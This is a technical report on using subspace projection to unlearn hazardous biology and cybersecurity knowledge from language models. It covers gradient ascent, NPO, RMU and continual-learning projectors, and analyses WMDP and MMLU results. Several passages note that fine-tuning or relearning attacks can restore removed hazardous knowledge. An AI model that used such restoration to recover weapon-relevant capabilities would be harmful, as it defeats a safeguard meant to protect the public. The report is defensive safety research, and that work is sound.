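# Subspace projection for removing hazardous knowledge from language models, and its limits with dual-use knowledge

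## Unlearning, dual-use knowledge and the argument for projection

Subspace projection is a way to change a trained neural network while preserving its existing skills. Researchers estimate which internal directions the network relies on for those skills, then remove the part of each training update that would act along them. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Researchers now also use it for unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This report concerns the unlearning of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

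Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and serious harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of anomaly detection. Knowing what unusual network activity looks like helps a power grid operator notice an intruder, but it also helps the intruder avoid being noticed. Because both need the same facts, a model that loses them can no longer help the operator with this task either.

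### Weights, activations and updates

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by large grids of numbers called weights, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they differ for every piece of text. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, each list holds 12,288 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A "direction" in that space specifies how much each number rises or falls relative to the others.

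The loss is a score for how badly the model is doing. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so it is near zero when the model was almost certain of that word and grows as the probability falls. For every weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would grow if that weight increased slightly. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps against the gradient to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process from already trained weights, using a smaller and more specialized collection of text.

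Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. It freezes a grid of weights $W_0$ and trains two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. A grid of 12,288 by 12,288 has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 adapter for it has about 49,000. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough. People with modest hardware can therefore alter a model whose weights are public, which affects how long unlearning lasts. The result also suggests that a useful change to a model may need only a few directions, which is close to the idea behind projection.

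### Forgetting by running training backwards

Unlearning needs two collections of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal unlearned model as one that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. This definition suits a request to delete one person's records, but it suits hazardous knowledge less well because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology, so the forget set can only be a sample.

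Li and colleagues built their forget set from biology papers on PubMed and passages about offensive security on GitHub. They gathered general biology and computing texts for the retain set, but then replaced them with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their unlearning method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar text could teach the removed knowledge back to the model. This is an early sign of trouble with dual-use subjects, since a biologist would want the retain set to protect the neighbouring material.

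The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training steps downhill on the loss; gradient ascent steps uphill on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what training did there. Researchers usually add ordinary training on the retain set, so that the whole objective to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets how hard the forgetting term pushes.

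This damages retained skills partly because the forgetting term has no floor. As the probability of a forget-set word approaches zero, its loss grows without limit, so the optimiser can always improve its objective by pushing the probability lower. Zhang and colleagues show this on a toy classifier. For an example with input $x$ to which the classifier gives its label probability $p$, the gradient on that label's weights is $(1-p)\,x$. Once the classifier has forgotten the label, $p$ is near zero and the gradient is still about $x$, so the steps don't shrink even though nothing remains to forget. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. In their tests on invented author biographies, gradient ascent alone soon drove the model's usefulness on other material to zero and left it writing gibberish. A retain term usually helps, but it can correct only the damage that shows up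 on the retain text.

Unlearning also damages other knowledge because that knowledge shares internal structure with what is being removed. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia and varied how much internal structure biology shared with everything else. They then ran the same unlearning algorithms, with the same data, on all six. At an equal level of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost about four times less performance on retained text under two algorithms, one of them a form of gradient ascent, and 1.3 times less under a third. Wybitul and colleagues concede that the training that separated the subjects may also have changed the models in other ways, but the experiment rules out the data and the algorithm as explanations for the difference.

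Two methods from 2024 still serve as baselines. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, treats the forget-set text as an answer that a human rater has rejected, and lowers its probability relative to the original model. Its gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original one and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The weight shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less likely.

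Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, trains a model with two loss terms. The first pushes one chosen layer's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector that later layers cannot use. The second keeps activations on retain text close to their original values. RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

### The two tests

Nearly all the work on hazardous knowledge uses the same two tests. One is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and deliberately left out the most dangerous facts. The questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, its components and closely related knowledge, on the theory that a model ignorant of these will also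 be ignorant of the more dangerous material.

MMLU measures general knowledge. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The questions came largely from practice exams and course material. Crowd workers with no special training answered 34.5% correctly, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 90%.

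Scoring works the same way on both tests. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the highest as its answer. Blind guessing scores 25%. An unlearning method should therefore bring WMDP down towards 25% and leave MMLU where it was. Li and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent, before and after RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
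|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU lowered these models' MMLU averages by only one or two points, but two of the three ended up at about chance in virology, and all three lost around 20 points or more in computer security. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, a 26-point fall in one would lower the average by less than half a point. The average can also fall much further. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran RMU on Llama-3.1-8B with different forget and retain data, and MMLU fell from 65.1 to 52.8 when they targeted cyber knowledge and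 to 45.5 when they targeted biology.

Many of MMLU's virology questions are also flawed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 100 questions per subject and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole test contains errors. In virology, the subject that matters most for dual-use biology, the figure was 57%, the highest of any subject, and in many cases the official answer was wrong. None of ten leading models of the time scored above 60% on the 100 virology questions, though the same models answered 86% to 93% of the questions without errors correctly. The usable range of the virology score therefore runs from 25% (chance) to perhaps 60%, and RMU took Zephyr-7B from near the top of that range to the bottom.

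A WMDP score can also overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. A model whose score recovers from 30% to 45% after some retraining may therefore have regained little more than the ability to guess which option looks right. To limit this problem, O'Brien and colleagues kept a subset of 868 questions, dropping every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

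The cyber questions have the same weakness. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined 28 of them after an attack on an unlearned model. On the questions where the attack had raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% on the rest. The sample is tiny, but one question about a software-testing tool can be answered by guessing from the name of a setting, max_len, which sets the maximum length of a test input.

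Low scores are also ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues tested models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disturbs activations on hazardous text. These models did badly on biology questions even when given a passage containing the answer. Missing knowledge cannot explain that result; the treatment had interfered with the models' ability to read about the subject. A developer who only wants the model to be unhelpful to an attacker may welcome this, but it makes a score near 25% weaker evidence than it seems that the knowledge is gone.

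WMDP tests facts, which are only part of what an attacker needs. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

### The argument for projection

Gradient ascent with a retain term and RMU both try to protect useful skills by balancing two terms, one that degrades the model and one that limits the degradation. The outcome depends on that balance and on what the retain text contains. Projection instead restricts the update itself. Researchers use retained data to estimate a protected subspace, which is the set of directions in which an update is not allowed to act. Orthogonal projection then removes the part of each update that lies in this subspace and keeps the part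 at right angles to it.

As a way to remove hazardous knowledge, this rests on four premises:

1. Retained skills occupy a limited part of the model's space.
2. An update kept out of that part leaves those skills intact.
3. Enough of the hazardous knowledge lies outside it to be removed.
4. What is removed there is hard to restore.

Researchers currently use this argument. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents an unlearning method based on orthogonal projection and tests it on WMDP, with Wikitext as the retain set. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, the method reduced biology and cyber accuracy further than RMU did and kept MMLU accuracy slightly higher. One would expect these results if the first three premises held at least roughly. But these are the same coarse scores as before, and the MMLU average can stay high even when accuracy on virology falls sharply.

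There is decent evidence that activations lie mostly in a small part of the available space. Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for, and the first few accounted for the overwhelming majority. This does not quite establish that skills are equally compact, because the remaining components formed a long tail of small contributions, and a specialised skill that few texts require could depend on directions in that tail. They also measured activations on forget-set text, so the compactness they found was in how the model processes the material to be removed.

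Linear algebra largely explains why a restricted update to a single layer leaves retained skills intact. It is harder to find data that represent those skills. If Wikitext is used to represent everything the model should keep, it has to cover vaccine design and intrusion detection as well as general topics such as the history of Portugal. The restriction does not protect a skill that uses directions absent from the retained data.

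Dual-use knowledge challenges the third premise most. If developers respond to the virology scores in the table by adding virology texts to the retained data, the protected subspace grows to cover what those texts use, and the room left for removing hazardous virology shrinks by the same amount. If they leave the texts out, the update can damage ordinary virology knowledge, much as RMU did. Projection gives developers a precise way to choose between these outcomes, but whether a good choice exists depends on how far hazardous and legitimate virology use different directions in the model, which is an empirical question.

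The claim that removed knowledge stays removed is the least secure at the outset, because fine-tuning on the cyber forget set was enough to undo RMU in Li and colleagues' own test. There is some reason to expect projection to do better. Xiao and colleagues find that retraining most easily reverses changes along the dominant directions, and a protected subspace will tend to keep updates out of those directions whenever retained text also uses them. But this resistance to retraining is strongest when hazardous and retained text share their dominant directions, which is also when the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge lies outside the protected subspace, where projection can remove it.

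## How continual learning protects old skills from new training

When a neural network learns one task and then trains on another, it usually becomes much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) report results for a network trained to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then trained only on 5 to 9. With ordinary training, its accuracy on all ten digits was 53.85%, roughly what a network would score if it knew only 5 to 9.

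Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues point out in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) that the same network can do both tasks if it trains on them together, so the network isn't too small. It forgets the first task because each gradient depends only on the current examples. A gradient computed on images of 7s contains no information about images of 2s, so a training step may overwrite weights that the network needs for 2s.

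Language models forget in the same way. *Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for T5-Large, an older Google model, on 15 text tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging whether a review is positive. The model averaged 7.4% across all 15 after fine-tuning on them one at a time, compared with 76.5% after training on all of them together.

Mixing old examples into the new training data helps preserve old skills, but those examples may be private or no longer available. Other methods penalise changes to individual weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Projection lets every weight change but restricts the directions in which they can change together.

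### Why some updates leave old outputs unchanged

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. Such a layer takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and multiplies it by a grid of weights $W$ to give the output $Wx$. Suppose the output should have been $y$, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12\|Wx-y\|^2$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_W L = (Wx-y)\,x^\top = \delta x^\top,$$

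where $\delta$ lists how far off each output was. The product $\delta x^\top$ is an outer product, meaning a grid whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i x_j$. Every row is therefore a scaled copy of the input. With other losses and more layers, $\delta$ comes from the layers above, but the gradient keeps this form, as Saha, Garg and Roy explain in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021).

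For a batch of new examples, the outer products add up. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top,$$

where $\delta_i$ is now the whole error list for example $i$. To see what this does to an old skill, feed the layer an input $x_{\text{old}}$ from an earlier task. Its output changes by

$$\Delta W\,x_{\text{old}} = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{old}}).$$

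The term in brackets is the dot product of the two inputs, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A new example changes an old output in proportion to this dot product, so the old output doesn't change when the inputs are at right angles and the dot product is zero.

New inputs are rarely at right angles to old ones by luck, so the methods enforce it. Let $V$ be a grid whose columns are directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, that together span the old inputs. These columns define the protected subspace. The part of any vector $x$ that lies in it is $VV^\top x$, and the projector

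$$P = I - VV^\top$$

removes that part, where $I$ is the identity, which leaves a vector as it is. Multiplying the update by $P$ on the right turns each $\delta_i x_i^\top$ into $\delta_i (Px_i)^\top$. Since $Px_{\text{old}} = 0$, the new update $\Delta W P$ has no effect on the layer's output for any old input.

Take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights $(2, 1)$, and suppose the old task uses only inputs along $(1, 0)$. The output for $(1, 0)$ is 2. A new task now produces the gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$. An ordinary step of size 0.5 moves the weights to $(1.7, 0.6)$, and the old output drops to 1.7. With $(1, 0)$ protected,

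$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the gradient becomes $(0, 0.8)$. The same step gives $(2, 0.6)$, and the old output is still 2.

The original gradient has squared length $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ and the projected one has 0.64, so projection keeps 64% of the squared length. For a small step, the new task's loss falls in proportion to the dot product of the original gradient with the step. Farajtabar and colleagues show that this product equals the squared length of the projected gradient, so the new task improves 64% as fast as it would without protection. If the projected gradient is zero, the new task doesn't improve at all. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) says that in this case "taking no step is the compatible outcome."

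The argument extends from one layer to a whole network. If the first layer's outputs on old data stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs, so its own projector can keep its outputs the same, and the same holds for every later layer. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) describes this as a theoretical guarantee that earlier knowledge is preserved, though the guarantee covers only inputs inside the protected subspace.

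The method also has practical gaps. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, to their output. Changing the bias shifts the output for every input, and projecting the weight grid doesn't prevent this. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and trained them with plain gradient steps. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can tilt a projected gradient back into the protected subspace. Muon, a newer optimiser, reshapes each layer's update as a whole, and Lu and colleagues had to build the constraint into its step.

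### Three ways to choose the directions

Zeng and colleagues called their method orthogonal weights modification (OWM). They collect the inputs that a layer received during earlier tasks as the columns of a grid $A$, and compute

$$P = I - A(A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive constant that keeps the matrix inverse stable. If $\alpha$ were zero and the columns independent, this would be exactly $I - VV^\top$. A positive $\alpha$ makes the protection gradual. Along a direction in which the old inputs have total squared length $s$, the projector removes a fraction $s/(s+\alpha)$ of the update: 90% if $s$ is nine times $\alpha$, but only half if they are equal. The old inputs needn't stay in memory, because a recursive formula updates $P$ after each batch from the batch's average input.

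On the digit test, OWM raised accuracy from 53.85% to 96.30%. An earlier version of the paper, *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (2018), also reports a test in which a classifier learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one at a time. With OWM, the classifier reached 75.24% accuracy, compared with 78.31% when it learned the categories together and 4.27% when it learned them in sequence without protection. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a separate network already trained on ImageNet turned the photographs into features, and OWM had to protect only a small classifier on top.

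Farajtabar and colleagues protect the network's final answers instead of each layer's inputs. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), treats all the weights as one long vector $w$. After each task, it takes a sample of examples and stores the gradient of the network's output for the correct class, $\nabla_w f_k(x; w)$. This is the direction in which a small change to the weights alters that output most. The method makes the stored gradients mutually orthogonal and then subtracts from each new gradient $g$ its component along every stored direction $v$:

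$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{v} \frac{\langle g, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\,v.$$

Gradients of the network's output are more useful to store than gradients of the old loss. When a network has learned an example well, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so it carries little information about what to protect. The output's gradient doesn't vanish in this way.

OGD did best on a benchmark that splits the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. After training on all five, the network still scored 98.6% on the first pair, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training and 99.6% for joint training. OGD did less well when each of five tasks scrambled the image pixels differently. Accuracy on the first task ended at 79.5%, well above the 60.6% of ordinary training but well below the 93.2% of joint training.

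OGD's protection is only approximate. A linear layer's output is linear in its weights, so in OWM the cancellation holds for a step of any size. A whole network's output is nonlinear in its weights, so gradients stored at the old weights gradually become outdated as the weights change. As expected, Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD performed worse with large learning rates. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are so wide that these gradients barely change during training, but real networks depart from this idealised setting.

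The other difficulty is storage. Each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task, which would amount to 1.4 trillion numbers for a model with seven billion weights. *FOGO* (2026) describes the storage requirement as prohibitive for large models.

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), from Saha and colleagues, goes back to using layer inputs but keeps only their main directions. After training on a task, it passes a sample of the training examples through the network and collects each layer's inputs. A singular value decomposition finds the direction along which these inputs have the greatest total squared length, then the direction at right angles to it with the next greatest, and so on. These directions are the principal components of the inputs, except that GPM doesn't subtract the mean first. The total squared length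 along direction $i$, often called its energy, is $\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the direction's singular value.

An energy threshold $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 fixes how many directions to protect. GPM takes the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \epsilon\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2),$$

and the first $k$ directions become the columns of $V$. If four directions carry 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the energy, a threshold of 0.95 protects two of them and a threshold of 0.99 protects three. New gradients $G$ become $G - GVV^\top$. After the next task, GPM sets aside the part of the new inputs that $V$ already covers, decomposes the rest, and adds columns until the threshold holds for that task too.

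Saha and colleagues compared all three methods on ten tasks with scrambled digit images. GPM averaged 93.91% accuracy, OWM 90.71% and OGD 82.56%, while joint training gave 96.70%. GPM also used about 400 times less memory than OGD. GPM's lead over OWM was far larger when they trained whole image networks on ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. GPM averaged 72.48% and lost no accuracy on earlier tasks, while OWM averaged 50.94% and lost about 30 points on them.

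### The price of protection

On the CIFAR-100 test, joint training reached 79.58% accuracy, about seven points more than GPM. GPM had no forgetting, so the gap arose because its network learned the tasks less well in the first place. This was partly because the network couldn't be updated along the protected directions and partly because it couldn't learn from all the data at once.

If a layer's inputs have $n$ dimensions and $V$ has $k$ columns, only $n-k$ dimensions remain for later updates. After training on five quite different image datasets, GPM had protected 78% of the available space. In a layer with that share protected, an update in a random direction would keep 22% of its squared length on average. Once the space is full, the network can learn nothing new. Zeng and colleagues describe the same limit using the rank of $P$, which is the number of dimensions left open and approaches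 zero as tasks accumulate. They suggest either increasing $\alpha$, which weakens the protection, or adding layers.

Lowering the threshold $\epsilon$ also makes room, but the directions left unprotected may be important. Energy measures how much of the sampled data uses a direction. Suppose one input in 200 needs a rare skill that has its own direction, and all inputs are about equally long. That direction has 0.5% of the energy, so even a threshold of 0.99 may leave it unprotected. Later training could then destroy the skill while barely changing the average score.

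*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) argues that GPM is too restrictive because it treats all its stored directions equally. It instead gives each direction an importance between 0 and 1 based on its singular value. The strongest direction gets full protection, and new training can still partly use the weaker ones. This is similar to what $\alpha$ does in OWM, and it has the same weakness with rare skills.

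OGD blocks weight changes in far fewer directions than GPM. In its digit experiments, it stored 200 directions per task for a network with about 90,000 weights. It blocks only changes that would affect the stored answers, whereas GPM blocks every change along a protected input direction, even those that wouldn't affect the final answer. But OGD protects an old example only if the example's gradient resembles a stored one.

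Recent methods for language models compromise between protecting old skills and leaving room for new training. Lu and colleagues identify the $k$ strongest input directions and $k$ strongest output directions of a layer's pretrained weights, and block only updates that connect one of these inputs to one of these outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and $k = 100$, this blocks 10,000 dimensions of the weight matrix, while protecting 100 input directions as GPM does would block 409,600. However, an update can still change what the layer does with a protected input, as long as the change is in other output directions.

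On the 15 text tasks, this method averaged 72.0%, and two other orthogonality-based methods reached 69.6% and 71.3%, so most of the damage from sequential training is avoidable. The results were less consistent when Lu and colleagues trained models on coding, then mathematics, then medicine. With the projection, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 32.9% on coding after the first stage, fell to 29.7% after mathematics and returned to 32.9% after medicine. With ordinary fine-tuning, its coding score fell from 31.1% to 19.1%. In the 1.5-billion-weight version, coding accuracy fell from 18.4% to 14.9% with the projection, no better than the 15.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues also found that if the correction was too strong, the model learned the current task less well.

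### When the new task is to forget

The same algebra applies if the gradient comes from a forget set. Let $x_f$ be the input that a layer receives from a piece of hazardous text. An unlearning step contributes $\delta x_f^\top$ to the gradient, and projection turns this into $\delta (Px_f)^\top$. The layer's output on the hazardous text itself then changes by

$$-\eta\,\delta\,(x_f^\top P x_f) = -\eta\,\delta\,\|Px_f\|^2.$$

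Only the part of $x_f$ outside the protected subspace contributes to forgetting. In the two-dimensional example, a hazardous input of $(0.6, 0.8)$ would allow forgetting at 64% of the unprotected speed, while an input of $(1, 0)$ would allow none, however many steps were taken. The projector preserves the layer's output on every input in the protected subspace, whatever the text is about. If hazardous text stays inside that subspace at every layer, the model's answers to it are protected as well as its answers on harmless topics such as cookery.

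A network learning a new task has more ways around this limit. Many different sets of weights can often solve the task, and developers can add layers if the network runs out of room. Adding layers doesn't remove hazardous knowledge from the weights that already hold it. The model also acquired that knowledge during the same pretraining as the skills to be kept, so there was no earlier stage at which a projector could have kept them apart. Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023) reused GPM's projector to make image classifiers forget. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, they warn that plain projection compromises unlearning when what the model should forget is strongly correlated with what it should retain.

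## Projection applied to forgetting

Hoang and colleagues built Projected-Gradient Unlearning for deletion requests, in which someone asks the owner of an image classifier to remove the influence of particular photographs. The method trains on the forget set with a loss whose main term is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Unlike the objective in gradient ascent, this term has a lower bound. It approaches zero as $p$ does, and the steps shrink as the classifier forgets. Before each step, GPM's projector removes the part of the gradient that lies along the main directions of the layer inputs produced by the retained images.

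The owner doesn't need to keep the retained photographs to find those directions. Let the columns of a grid $R$ be a layer's inputs for all the training images. The directions depend only on $RR^\top$, which is a sum with separate terms for each image, so

$$R_rR_r^\top = RR^\top - R_fR_f^\top,$$

where $R_r$ holds the inputs from retained images and $R_f$ those from the images to forget. The owner computes $RR^\top$ once after training and subtracts the relevant terms when a request arrives. The stored directions also remain usable for later requests, because each update barely changes the layers' outputs on retained images. But the subtraction needs a complete forget set, which nobody has for virology.

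In one test, Hoang and colleagues made a classifier unlearn 500 images from one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Afterwards, its error rate on the retained images was 0.05%, compared with 0.04% for a network retrained from scratch without the 500. On new images, the error rates were 9.86% for the unlearned network and 9.78% for the retrained one. Unlearning took 88 seconds, compared with 1,021 seconds for retraining.

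These results support the second premise, that an update kept out of the protected subspace leaves retained skills intact. But the task was easier than unlearning hazardous virology, which requires a model to lose part of a subject. The classifier only had to forget 500 photographs, not what their class looks like. Both networks still labelled about 90% of the removed photographs correctly, because they had learned the class from other photographs.

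### Projecting away from retained gradients

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts projection to language models. Like OGD, the method treats all the weights as one vector $\theta$. A small update $\Delta\theta$ changes the loss on a retained example $x$ by about $g(x)\cdot\Delta\theta$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of that loss. This linear estimate is called the first-order change.

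Let $T$ be the set of all weighted sums of the retained examples' gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove that the first-order change is zero for every group of retained examples exactly when $\Delta\theta$ is at right angles to everything in $T$. A group's gradient is the sum of its members' gradients, so it lies in $T$, and the change is zero if $\Delta\theta$ is at right angles to $T$. Conversely, if the change is zero for every group, it is zero for each example alone, so $\Delta\theta$ is at right angles to each gradient and therefore to every weighted sum of them.

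The condition has to hold for every group because the total loss can stay the same while the loss on some groups rises. Suppose two retained examples have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the update is a small multiple of $(1, -1)$. The total loss doesn't change to first order, but the loss on one example rises by as much as the loss on the other falls. A model could therefore keep its average score while getting better at one skill and worse at another.

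Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forgetting loss, and let $P$ be the projector that removes the part of a vector lying in $T$. Among permitted steps of a given length, the one along $-Pg_f$ lowers the forgetting loss fastest. Permitted steps are orthogonal to $T$, so only $Pg_f$ contributes to their dot product with $g_f$, and that dot product is most negative when the step points directly against $Pg_f$. Any step of the same length that lowered the forgetting loss faster would change the loss on some retained example to first order.

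The full update also includes ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\Delta\theta = -\rho\,(Pg_f + \beta g_r),$$

where $g_r$ is the retained gradient, $\rho$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets the strength of the retained training. Since $g_r$ lies in $T$, the second term doesn't interfere with the first, and it lowers the retained loss.

Zhou and colleagues respond to the worry that projection weakens forgetting. They point out that a step along $-Pg_f$ still lowers the forgetting loss unless $Pg_f$ is zero, in which case no permitted step could lower it to first order. They therefore attribute failure in that case to a conflict between the two goals rather than to the method. This is correct, but forgetting is also very slow when $Pg_f$ is nonzero but very small.

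Adam scales each weight's gradient by a separate factor, which can undo the projection. Suppose the retained gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the projected forgetting gradient is $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to it. If Adam's factors are 1 and 3, the step runs along $(1, -3)$, which is no longer perpendicular to $(1, 1)$, so the retained loss changes. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by including Adam's factors in the dot product used for the projection. This projection turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1.5, -0.5)$, which Adam then scales to $(1.5, -1.5)$, perpendicular to $(1, 1)$. The correction is approximate in practice because Adam also mixes in gradients from earlier steps.

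The published algorithm weakens the guarantee by keeping parts of the forgetting gradient along protected directions where the forgetting and retained gradients have opposite signs. It keeps these parts up to a limit, which is half the length of $Pg_f$ by default. Because the update steps against the forgetting gradient, they move the model in a direction that increases the retained loss, although Zhou and colleagues argue that keeping them lowers it. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on signs may lose the guarantee.

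In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) propose OrthoGrad, which projects the unlearning gradient away from the gradient of each retained example in the current batch instead of from their average. They tested it on a speech recogniser that had to stop transcribing one speaker. When they trained only low-rank adapters, OrthoGrad raised the word error rate on standard test recordings from 11.1% to 16.4%, while using the average gradient raised it to 41.2%.

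Gradient Rectified Unlearning (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *GRU*, 2025) is more permissive. It changes the forgetting gradient only if the step would raise the average retained loss, and then removes only the component along the average retained gradient. It would therefore allow the update along $(1, -1)$ that trades one skill for another. To reduce noise, it averages the retained gradient over recent batches.

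### Invented authors and real cyber knowledge

Zhou and colleagues tested their method mainly on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors, then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The main measure is extraction strength, the share of an original answer that the model can complete exactly. It should be low for forgotten authors and high for retained ones.

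Projection was added to eight existing unlearning methods and tested on three Llama models with all three sizes of forget set, for a total of 72 comparisons. It raised extraction strength on retained authors in 66 of them and raised a combined score for general usefulness in 62. On forgotten authors, extraction strength fell in 38 comparisons, stayed the same in 13 and rose in 21. Projection protected retained knowledge fairly reliably but improved forgetting in only about half the cases.

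The largest gains came with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model. On the eight-billion-weight model with the 1% forget set, projection lowered extraction strength on forgotten authors from 0.31 to 0.12, while extraction strength on retained authors stayed near 0.83. On the three-billion-weight model with the 5% forget set, it lowered extraction strength on forgotten authors from 0.25 to 0.11 and raised it on retained authors from 0.61 to 0.80. Projection also improved SimNPO on MUSE, a benchmark of books and news articles. Extraction strength on forgotten books fell from 0.14 to 0.08, and answers about retained material became more accurate.

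Two further tests help to explain these gains. In the first, SimNPO without projection had a forgotten extraction strength of 0.39. Ordinary projection lowered it to 0.21, and adjusting for Adam lowered it only a little further, to 0.17. In the second, on the smallest model, forgotten extraction strength fell from 0.28 to 0.12 whether the method stored 1, 8 or 32 protected directions for each group of weights. This suggests that projection does not work by shielding many separate skills, since more directions should then have helped. A single direction can represent little more than the average retained behaviour, although the method updates it during training.

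The results on WMDP's cyber questions are much weaker. Zhou and colleagues report that projection lowered hazardous accuracy by a relative 0.36%. SimNPO's accuracy fell from 41.92% to 41.77%, or 0.15 percentage points, which is about three of the 1,987 questions. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Zephyr-7B, which scored 44.5% on the cyber questions and 58.5% on MMLU before unlearning. The methods SatImp, UNDIAL, CEU and WGA reshape the forgetting loss in different ways.

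| Unlearning method | WMDP cyber, without → with projection | MMLU, without → with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 24.2 → 23.8 | 47.7 → 49.4 |
| NPO | 34.6 → 36.7 | 54.2 → 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 → 41.8 | 56.6 → 56.6 |
| SatImp | 41.8 → 41.6 | 56.5 → 56.7 |
| UNDIAL | 38.3 → 37.9 | 56.0 → 56.1 |
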